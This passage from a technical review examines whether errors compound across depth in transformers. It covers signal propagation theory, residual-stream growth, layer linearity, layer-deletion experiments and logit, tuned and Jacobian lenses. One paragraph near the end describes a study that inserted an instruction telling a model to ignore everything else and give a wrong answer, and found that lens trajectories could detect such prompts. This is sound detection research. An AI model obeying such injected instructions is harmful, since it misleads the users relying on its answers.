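Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review what happens to such networks as they become infinitely deep. Dividing the updates by $\sqrt{L}$ makes the stream move across depth like a particle driven by random noise, while dividing them by $L$ makes it change smoothly, as in a differential equation. Transformers trained with the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit matters more, and they list as an open problem whether real, finite networks are properly understood as approximations to such limits.

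### Transformers with random weights

A transformer processes many tokens at once, and attention mixes them. In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (2024), Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues found that an order-chaos transition still occurs despite this mixing and the skip connections. They tracked the average length of the token vectors and the average angle between them. Random attention averages tokens, which pulls them together. The MLP can pull tokens together or push them apart, depending on the size of its weights.

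Each block in the model computes $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,x + \alpha f(x)$, where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the update. When $\alpha^2 = 1/8$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of the MLP weights is below about 2, all tokens collapse onto a single direction. When $\sigma_w$ is larger, they repel one another until every pair is separated by the same angle. Simulations of 16-layer transformers with 256 tokens matched these predictions closely.

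Cowsik and colleagues derive two exponents. The angle exponent describes whether nearly parallel tokens converge or separate. The gradient exponent describes the average size of the whole network's Jacobian. It is more relevant to errors, because an error is a difference in the same token between two runs, whereas the angle exponent compares different tokens within one run. The exponents change sign at different weight sizes. Between those sizes, the tokens collapse together while the network amplifies a typical disturbance, so token collapse doesn't rule out error growth.

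They also trained 16-layer transformers to recognise dishes in photographs, starting from many weight sizes and update strengths. The test loss was lowest when both exponents were close to zero at the start of training, and the two exponents together predicted it well. Both exponents tended to be higher in transformers whose tokens can't attend to later ones, as in language models, but the overall pattern was similar.

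The exponential laws in this model depend on an unusual skip connection. The factor $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ shrinks the existing stream slightly at every block, which keeps the stream's length near a fixed value. A standard transformer uses a factor of 1. Most current models also normalise only the input to each block, and *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) notes that this leaves the main stream unnormalised, so it can grow with depth.

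This growth weakens the later blocks. Suppose the stream starts with a variance of 1 and every random block adds 1. Normalisation divides the disturbance that block $\ell$ receives by the stream's size, so the squared disturbance grows by a factor of $1 + g/\ell$, where $g$ is the block's squared response to a disturbance of its normalised input. If $g = 2$, the disturbance relative to the stream's size grows fivefold over 48 blocks and sevenfold over 96. This growth follows a power law in depth, even though each block doubles the squared size of any disturbance in its normalised input. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect disturbances to grow exponentially in a standard transformer before training.

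Later work mostly refines the account of attention. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, criticise Cowsik and colleagues' approximation of attention because it misses what happens when the attention weights start out large. Each token then attends to a few arbitrary others, and skip connections can't prevent this. Their own theory is exact for infinitely long texts. When they trained 60-layer models on short stories, training failed both when all tokens collapsed together and when attention concentrated on a few tokens, as the theory predicted. They also calculate that tokens collapse much later when normalisation comes before each block than when it comes after.

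*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds a similar threshold in a simplified model. At or below a critical sharpness, attention draws tokens together even with a skip connection. But *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that the randomness of the initial weights can keep tokens from collapsing completely, and two tokens can even settle in opposite directions. Much of this literature is therefore about too much order, which, like chaos, can make a deep transformer fail.

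### From random weights to trained ones

None of these calculations describes a trained language model, but Simon and colleagues explain when they might. In one kind of infinitely wide network, training changes the output a lot but barely changes the weights or hidden activations, so the sensitivity calculated at the start should still hold at the end. But such a network doesn't learn new features, which are what interpretability researchers want to explain. In the other kind, the hidden activations do change, and the initial value of $\chi$ is a poor predictor of the final one. Farid found that training makes individual layers stretch disturbances more, which suggests that real transformers do move away from their initial state.

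The argument from training therefore supports only the conclusion that a very deep plain network probably started near the edge of chaos if it trained successfully. The network may have moved since, and only measurements on the trained model can show how far.

Real networks also have finite width, though the theory matches simulations well for a tanh network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024, *Opening the Black Box*) note that in real networks the edge of chaos and the depth scale differ from their predicted values, and that nobody can yet calculate the trainable range accurately for a given architecture. They estimate this range by training small auxiliary networks to reconstruct the input from each layer of an untrained network. Away from the edge of chaos, the reconstructions of different digits eventually become the same image.

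The most important limitation for explanation errors is that $\chi$ describes a disturbance in a random direction. Consider 48 very wide random layers with no nonlinearity and $\chi = 1$. A typical disturbance keeps its size. A disturbance in the direction that the whole stack stretches most grows by a factor of about 11.5. Multiplying the worst-case growth of each layer would give $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion. The theory of random networks explains why $2^{48}$ is far too pessimistic, but we can't use it to determine where between 1 and 11.5 the growth of an explanation's errors falls, because those errors needn't point in a random direction.

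## How much each layer changes the residual stream

The size of each layer's update is the easiest thing to measure in a trained model. The case against chaos relies partly on transformer layers being near-identity, meaning that each one adds an update much smaller than the residual stream. This is true of many layers, but in most models it is less true of early layers than late ones. Small updates can also add up to a large change.

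The most direct measure is the length of the update divided by the length of the stream, $r = \|f(x)\|/\|x\|$. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, computed it for the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. They capped their plots for the 8B and 405B versions at 1.5, so some updates were apparently longer than the stream. Qwen3 32B was the only model they examined whose late layers mattered more than its early ones.

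Another measure is the cosine of the angle between the stream before a layer and the stream after it. The cosine is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the two are at right angles. *Transformer Dynamics* measures it in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The cosine rises with depth, and attention turns the stream less than the MLP does. Most individual coordinates also keep much of their value, with correlations above 0.8 between neighbouring measurements even in the earliest layers.

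Csordás and colleagues also found cosines close to 1, but they don't think these reveal much. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the stream vectors of two random tokens tend to point in nearly the same direction, so a high cosine between neighbouring layers is partly a property of the space these vectors lie in.

The cosine also makes updates look smaller than they are. If an update is at right angles to the stream and $r$ times as long, the cosine between the stream before and after the update is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. An update a fifth as long as the stream gives 0.98, and one half as long still gives 0.89. These small changes can add up over many layers. If 80 layers in a row each add an update a fifth as long as the current stream, in unrelated directions, the final vector has a cosine of only about 0.21 with the first, even though each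 layer is close to the identity.

As the earlier sine example illustrated, neither measure shows how an update responds to an error.

### The stream gets longer

*Transformer Dynamics* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the length of the updates stays roughly constant over the early layers and then rises, most steeply in the last third. Later updates still change the stream's direction less, because the stream has grown. The *Primer* cites Heimersheim and Turner's 2023 observation that the stream grows exponentially in several language models. In GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total.

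This exponential growth is in the length of a single stream, so it isn't chaos, which concerns the difference between two runs. If the residual connection carried an error through those 36 layers unchanged, the error would end up about a fifth as large relative to the stream, because the stream grows.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that adding layer updates tends to lengthen the residual stream unless the updates systematically point against it. If the updates are independent and equally long, as in a random network, the stream's length grows like $\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Even then, *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that a later layer needs an update about as long as the stream to overwrite its contents.

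Exponential growth is much faster than square-root growth and requires later layers to write ever larger updates. The *Primer* reports that the matrices that write into the stream grow with depth at a similar rate, but the matrices that read from it don't. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Csordás and colleagues found that the updates grew more slowly than the stream. They suspect that the cause is weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

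The value of $r$ depends on the direction of the update as well as the growth rate. An update that lengthens the stream by 4.5 percent is 4.5 percent as long as the stream if the two point the same way, but about 30 percent as long if they are at right angles.

Length is also a poor guide to how much a change will affect the next layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that normalisation makes the stream's scale matter little, and a few directions can account for most of the length. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that 2 of the 768 directions held 90 percent of the variance after block 3 of GPT-2. Keeping only the 256 highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 99.9 percent of the variance, but perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 47 to 145. The discarded part was only about 3 percent of the stream's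 variation when measured by length, so a change that is tiny by these measures can seriously worsen the model's predictions.

### How linear the layers are

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a single matrix can predict the stream after a layer from the stream before it. They collected the vectors of many tokens into matrices $X$ (before) and $Y$ (after), subtracted the averages, and scaled each matrix to a total size of 1. Their linearity score is

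$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde X A - \tilde Y\|^2$$

where the tildes mark the scaled matrices and $A$ ranges over all matrices. A perfectly linear layer scores 1. The layers of GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models scored about 0.99.

Such a score can be high just because the layer's update is small. Suppose that a layer's update is a tenth as long as the stream ($r = 0.1$) and that no matrix can predict any of it. A matrix that copies the stream misses only $r^2/(1+r^2)$ of the total, or about 1 percent, so the layer scores 0.99 even though its update isn't linear at all. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the previous layer's stream and scored the update alone, linearity fell significantly, and they partly attribute the original scores to small updates. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a tool for studying models that handle images as well as text, also includes scores that exclude the residual part.

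When Salfati fitted a linear map to the update alone in Mistral 7B, it explained 17 percent of the first block's update, 58 percent at block 15 and 93 percent in the last block. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted the MLPs alone. In GPT-2, the explained share ranged from 99.6 percent in the third block to 22 percent in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its most linear blocks were at different depths, so each block's linearity seems to be learned.

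For GPT-2, however, Salfati reports about 95 percent at every depth. Salfati's fit covers both attention and the MLP, and its formula doesn't subtract the average update, so an update that is nearly the same for every token would count as accurately predicted. This may explain much of the disagreement.

Layers that take smaller steps can be less linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty for changing the residual stream's direction. The penalty brought neighbouring states closer together, but the linearity score fell at every layer. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model compensated with more nonlinear processing.

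A good linear fit also holds only for inputs like those used to make it. Replacing Mistral's last block with a linear map raised perplexity by just 1.71, but when Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, the quality of the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement changed the inputs to the later ones, so the later linear maps fitted worse. This is the kind of compounding the sceptic worries about, although the approximations were crude. Salfati attributes the failure to accumulated errors and shifted inputs, and does not claim that the errors grew exponentially.

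### Removing layers

Deleting a layer amounts to explaining it as doing nothing. The error in that explanation is the layer's whole update, so deletion experiments provide some evidence about how errors propagate, which measurements of update size can't.

Before the transformer was introduced, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a 110-layer image classifier with skip connections. Most deletions had no noticeable effect, whereas deleting any one layer of VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced performance to chance. Deleting or shuffling more blocks of the residual network raised its error smoothly. They explain this by counting paths. A signal can go through or around each of the 54 blocks, which gives $2^{54}$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact.

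Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of the original's prediction accuracy, and swapping did less harm than deleting. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) likewise reports that the first layer was crucial, but that deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

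These results count against very rapid error growth. If relative errors grew by 50 percent per layer, deleting an update a tenth as long as the stream would produce an error as large as the stream within six layers, and the output would bear little relation to the original. Slower growth is harder to exclude, since at 5 percent per layer the same error would reach only 70 percent of the stream after 40 layers. A deletion is also a large disturbance in one particular direction, and a tiny disturbance may not behave the same way.

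In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested removals far more thoroughly. They divided four models into groups of two layers and tried removing every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), which produced about 53,000 pruned models. A few groups were critical, meaning that removing one of them alone more than doubled perplexity. Llama 3.1 8B had 3 critical groups out of 16 and Gemma 3 4B had 5 out of 17, usually the first ones. The table gives the perplexity after the best removal of eight layers. In the last column, a linear map replaces each run of removed layers, and the layers are chosen to give the best result with this repair.

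| Model | Layers | Intact | Best 8 layers removed | Best 8 removed, with linear repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

Removing a quarter of Llama's layers more than doubles its perplexity, even with the best choice of layers, so the layers are less redundant than single deletions suggest. Outside the critical groups, removing two nearby groups does more damage than the two separate removals combined, and this effect fades over a distance of roughly 3 to 6 layers. The extra damage can arise without amplification. Su and colleagues show that for small disturbances, the KL divergence at the output grows with the square of the disturbance, so two equal errors that point the same way produce four times the KL divergence of one, even if no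 layer amplifies either error.

Removing the layers that change the residual stream least can still break the model. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed the layer that changed the stream's direction least from Llama 3 8B and two other models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up while they removed late layers, then collapsed abruptly once they reached the early and middle ones. With half the layers gone, the remaining hidden states still resembled the intact model's, but the model could no longer answer the questions.

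The effect of removing layers depends just as much on the test. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that pruned models could regain up to 90 percent of their performance on classification tasks after further training. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, pruning cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 79.3 percent to 0.9 percent, and training on similar problems raised it only to 51.5 percent. Removing a single layer could sharply reduce maths or coding performance, while summarisation mostly survived. The depth of the layers that caused these drops differed between models. Removing certain middle layers damaged simple arithmetic even when only the first token of the answer was scored, so the failures don't come only from mistakes that accumulate over a long text.

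Vision and protein transformers show similar redundancy. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the image model DINOv2 can lose up to 40 attention or MLP components with no drop in average accuracy. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, examined 26 protein models and found that skipping late layers usually changed later computations very little. In ESM3, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mostly the earliest ones.

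A network can tolerate losing a layer and still be fragile to some small changes. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off 3 of the 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model made it collapse, raising perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Such neurons cluster in the outer layers. An explanation of the model could score extremely well on average and still be useless if it got those three neurons wrong.

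### Refinement or rewriting

Many researchers read the deletion results as support for iterative refinement, the idea that each layer slightly improves a prediction already in the stream. On this view, skipping one layer would leave a slightly worse prediction for later layers to improve. Lad and colleagues accept part of this but propose four overlapping stages. The earliest layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features that do little to improve the next-token prediction. Layers start turning these features into predictions only about halfway through the network, and the last layers sharpen those predictions.

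The direction of the updates supports this division. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each layer's update and the stream it is added to. A positive cosine means that the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative cosine means that it erases some of it, and a cosine of zero means that it writes something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, then briefly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, it changed sharply to positive as the layers began to strengthen existing content. These averages are rough, because when a layer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine reflects only the erasing. The *Primer* describes more specific evidence from a small transformer, in which several attention heads remove information that a head in the first layer wrote.

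Erasing a feature can help or hurt an explanation, and the cosine doesn't show which. If a later layer subtracts the value it reads for that feature, it also removes any error in that value. If it subtracts a fixed vector, the error stays and may become a larger part of what is left.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates strongly. Layers in the second half had little influence on one another, although the model's predictions still depended on them. They also had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. In this model, refinement is a fair description of the second half, while early layers build on each other's results. This suggests that an explanation error in an early layer has more opportunities to spread. But the measure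 took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so it is a better guide to how much a layer can influence later ones than to how much it typically does.

### Designs that change the skip path

All of these models copy the stream forward with a weight of exactly 1. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed in 2024, loosen this. The network keeps several parallel streams, often four, and each layer mixes them with a learned matrix $H$ before adding its update:

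$$X^{\ell+1} = H^\ell X^\ell + \text{update}$$

Each row of $X$ is one stream. Without the updates, the streams after $L$ layers would be $H^{L-1}\cdots H^0 X^0$, and nothing keeps this product close to the identity. Researchers at DeepSeek found that in a 27-billion-parameter model the product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000, and that training became unstable. For any given set of matrices the mixing is linear, so it can amplify an error, meaning a difference between two sets of streams, by as much as it amplifies the streams.

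DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the entries of each $H$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. Every new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't enlarge an error however many layers there are. In practice the largest amplification was a factor of about 1.6, because the algorithm only approximates the constraint. The constraint doesn't apply to the layers' updates, and a small error can still change those a lot.

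Other designs try to stop the stream's growth from weakening the later layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* discusses one that divides the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt{\ell}$ and another that keeps the stream itself at a fixed length. Fixing the length may also make the network more sensitive to errors in its earlier layers, because in random networks the stream's growth keeps relative errors from growing exponentially.

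## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The reply to the sceptic also relies on readable intermediate predictions. Researchers read these predictions with a lens, a method that decodes the residual stream from the middle of a network as if it came from the final layer. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the lens, since the three main lenses can each give a different reading of the same vector.

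### Three lenses and one prompt

The logit lens applies the model's own last steps, normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, directly to the stream after layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^\ell)\right)$$

The prediction read from layer $\ell$ is the one the model would make if it skipped all its later layers. Chen, Xu and colleagues show in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that this prediction is the constant term of a Taylor-like expansion around $x^\ell$. They warn that the remainder, which contains everything the later layers contribute, need not vanish even if one keeps more terms.

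The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first passes the stream through a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Training adjusts them to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, while the model stays fixed.

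Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed the Jacobian lens. It also uses one matrix per layer, but calculates it from the model's derivatives:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell x^\ell)\right), \qquad M_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^\ell_t}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a tiny change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A token therefore scores highly if the current vector tends, across many contexts, to make the model produce that token now or later. If $M_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this method would be the logit lens.

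Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one prompt, the answer was "red", which the model reached with Mars as an intermediate step. The table shows the top token at different depths, measured as a percentage of the layers.

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 38% to about 58% | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
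| Above about 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Last few layers | "red" | "red" | "red" |

With the tuned lens alone, the model appears to settle on its answer just over a third of the way through its layers. The other two lenses show a further step after that point.

### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

In 2020, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens and tested it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of roughly the right kind, which later layers improved. After "model with 175", for instance, the early guess was "million", the final guess was a comma, and the correct word was "billion". After "an aut", an intermediate layer gave "oreceptor", and the final guess was "oregressive". In most cases, the final top guess already ranked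 high by the middle of the network.

Some predictions formed much later. In one test, a text mentioned plasma as a state of matter, then repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" but stopped before the last word. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last layers. In another test, the text repeated itself several times, and only the upper half of the network reflected the pattern. In these cases, the later layers did more than refine an earlier prediction.

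The input was also surprisingly hard to find after a single layer, where the decoded distribution looked more like the final output than like the input token. Commenters pointed out that nostalgebraist was comparing distributions by KL divergence, which is not a distance. It changes if the two distributions are swapped, and its values for successive steps don't add up to the length of a path. Measured from the input, the jump was much smaller, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The objection also applies to claims of smooth convergence, because KL divergence can fall steadily without the vectors moving steadily.

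nostalgebraist offers two reasons why the lens works at all. The form $x + f(x)$ makes it easy for a layer to leave the stream alone, so successive layers tend to use the same coordinates. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, also favours spreading a computation over many layers. A weight of size 1 in one layer costs 1, while weights of 0.1 in ten layers cost only 0.1 altogether.

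### Bias and drift

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several other models. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with a modified lens that kept the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top predicted token at more than half the layers was often just the input token.

Even a readable logit lens can be systematically wrong. Averaged over a large body of text, its predictions should give each token the same probability as the final layer's predictions do. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, so the lens's average probability for a typical output token was too low by a factor of about 16 to 32. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

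Part of the problem is that the logit lens leaves out the later updates, which amounts to assuming that they sum to zero. If their average sum is not zero, the network may rely on that average as a constant, which the tuned lens supplies through the vector $b_\ell$.

The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for representational drift, the tendency of a network to encode the same information in different directions at different depths. Belrose and colleagues measured drift by comparing how the coordinates of the stream vary together at each layer. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with huge variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. When these two are excluded, the similarity between layers falls smoothly as they get farther apart. A tuned lens fitted to one layer usually lost only a modest amount of accuracy on nearby layers, and it transferred best between layers with similar statistics.

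With both corrections, predictions converged smoothly in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and perplexity fell from each layer to the next. This is probably the best evidence any lens has produced for gradual refinement. But these curves average over 16.4 million tokens, and an average can fall smoothly even if individual predictions change abruptly at different depths.

This result also holds in networks without attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) fitted tuned lenses to Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of recurrent network that carry information from token to token in a state of fixed size. Perplexity again fell with every layer. They argue that the method only needs residual blocks that normalise their input, which these networks share with transformers. In a small Mamba model, the earliest layers decoded to the input token.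 They attribute this to Mamba's use of the same matrix for its input and output vocabularies. Sharing the matrix can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 also does this and its early layers almost never decode to the input token.

Belrose and colleagues also tested the idea of refinement without a lens. If the updates are small, the change in the loss over the remaining layers is approximately

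$$\mathcal{L}(x^L) - \mathcal{L}(x^i) \approx \sum_{j \ge i} \left\langle f^j(x^j),\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^j} \right\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss from decoding $x$ directly, and each term is negative if the update points in a direction that lowers the loss. In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time at every layer, so the layers do tend to improve the current prediction. The cosine's magnitude never exceeded 0.05. That is far more than chance in a space of 8 million dimensions, but it leaves over 99 percent of the update's squared length at right angles to the gradient. Most of each update therefore has no direct effect on the current prediction, and a lens that decodes only that prediction will largely miss it.

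### Whether the model uses what a lens finds

Both the logit lens and the tuned lens may decode information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes this criticism and notes that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

Belrose and colleagues tried to answer this objection with two experiments. They searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and erasing even directions with almost no influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

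The other experiment tested whether the lens and the model respond similarly to the same change. For one token at a time, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the lens's ten most influential directions with values from a different text, then compared the change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's. In Pythia 160M, the two changes were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

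These experiments bear more directly on error growth than a falling perplexity curve does, because they disturb the stream and measure the effect on the output. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and so does the cosine-like comparison in the second experiment. Both scores could be perfect even if the model's response were ten times as strong as the lens's. Belrose and colleagues also chose the directions for their influence on the lens, and an explanation's errors could lie in directions that the lens ignores.

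### Concepts that are neither input nor next token

The Jacobian lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared at intermediate layers. When they told it to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". In the last few layers, it changed to the next piece of the sentence the model was copying.

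Intermediate predictions can appear in the same order as the steps of a calculation. For $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the number 21 reached the top of the readout in Claude Opus 4.5 at about 71 percent of the depth, 42 roughly 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The example also shows that some error growth comes from correct arithmetic. If an explanation gave 20 instead of 21 for the first sum, the doubling step would turn an error of 1 into an error of 2.

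Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these concepts by swapping them. The lens's score for each token rises along a particular direction in the stream, and they exchanged the stream's components along two such directions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, random swaps of this kind produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is good evidence that the model computes the intermediate concept first and then uses it.

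They also compared how well the lenses recover known intermediate concepts in six kinds of task, and the Jacobian lens did best in all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word association, and substantial for translation, rhyme planning, typing errors and the order of arithmetic operations. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost none of the concepts in the association and rhyme tasks, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

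The ranking changes completely when the lenses are judged by how well they match the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's output, is best at every depth and gives the smoothest curve. The Jacobian lens, which best reveals the intermediate steps, is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Its accuracy is near zero in most early layers, rises slowly through the middle, and jumps in the last few. The smooth convergence that the reply relies on therefore comes partly from the choice of lens.

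In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails to read these layers or the layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers. The lens can name only single-token concepts, so "blackmail" shows up as "black".

An informal replication on GPT-2 found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The replication used only 30 sequences to fit the lens, but using 150 gave nearly the same result for the small model. This is limited evidence against the Jacobian lens, because the replication mainly tested how well each lens recovered the model's own next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens to be the worst of the three on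 that test. The replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more damaging because its average includes effects on later positions. However, a separate replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with 25 fitting prompts, reproduced several of the original findings. The lens seems most likely to be a poor predictor in small models and a useful detector of intermediate concepts in large ones, but nobody has established at what model size the change happens.

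### From a readable stream to a smooth computation

A network's readability can change while its response to errors stays the same. nostalgebraist observes that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 and still be unreadable with the logit lens, if each layer first rotated the residual stream and later layers allowed for the rotation. Rotation preserves lengths, so every error would be exactly as large as in GPT-2. The two models would amplify errors equally, although the logit lens gives sensible guesses only for GPT-2.

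A tuned lens could undo the rotation. It uses a single matrix and a single constant, fixed for all texts, to translate a layer's vectors into fairly good predictions of the output. Its success suggests that the later layers act consistently on average. But a lens that is off by 0.1 bits on 99 percent of tokens and by 10 bits on the rest has an average error of only about 0.2 bits. An explanation that relied on it could still fail badly on one token in a hundred.

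The path to a prediction varies with the context. Belrose and colleagues added a malicious instruction to multiple-choice prompts for Pythia 12B, telling the model to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. On five of nine tasks, the trajectory of tuned-lens predictions distinguished these prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. They also gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models worked examples with wrong answers. Accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. In that case the later layers overturned a better prediction, so a good intermediate prediction may not survive to the output.

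A trained map can also skip the steps it is supposed to reveal. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" at a depth where the Jacobian lens showed only "color". Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens uses early clues about what kind of token the answer will be to predict the most likely token of that kind. Its training encourages this because the loss depends only on how well the map matches the output.

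In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens reads the stream hardly any better than the logit lens. Its matrix is effectively the identity there, and almost all of its advantage comes from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. Without the constant, the two lenses give nearly identical predictions. The tuned lens's lower perplexity at these depths is therefore not evidence that the model has begun to form the right answer.

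The Jacobian lens averages the derivatives that determine how errors grow. Large derivatives with opposite signs cancel in this average, so the lens does not settle whether errors grow. If the derivative along a direction is 10 in one context and $-8$ in another, the average is 1. In an extreme case, the sine layer from the section on error propagation has a derivative that averages exactly 1 over evenly spread inputs. An average Jacobian would therefore make it look like a layer that does nothing, even though it typically enlarges a tiny difference fivefold.

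Still, the Jacobian lens gives some evidence against very fast growth, because large derivatives cancel only when averaged over enough contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for their lens to beat the other two. Suppose each context's Jacobian has a shared part of size 1 and a part that varies at random. Ten prompts of 128 tokens have 1,280 positions. If these count as independent, averaging shrinks the random part by a factor of about 36. With growth of 50 percent per layer over 40 layers, the random part could reach 11 million. After averaging, it would still be about 300,000 times as large as the shared part, so the lens would show only noise. With growth of 5 percent per layer, the random part would reach 7 and average down to 0.2, which a lens could probably tolerate.

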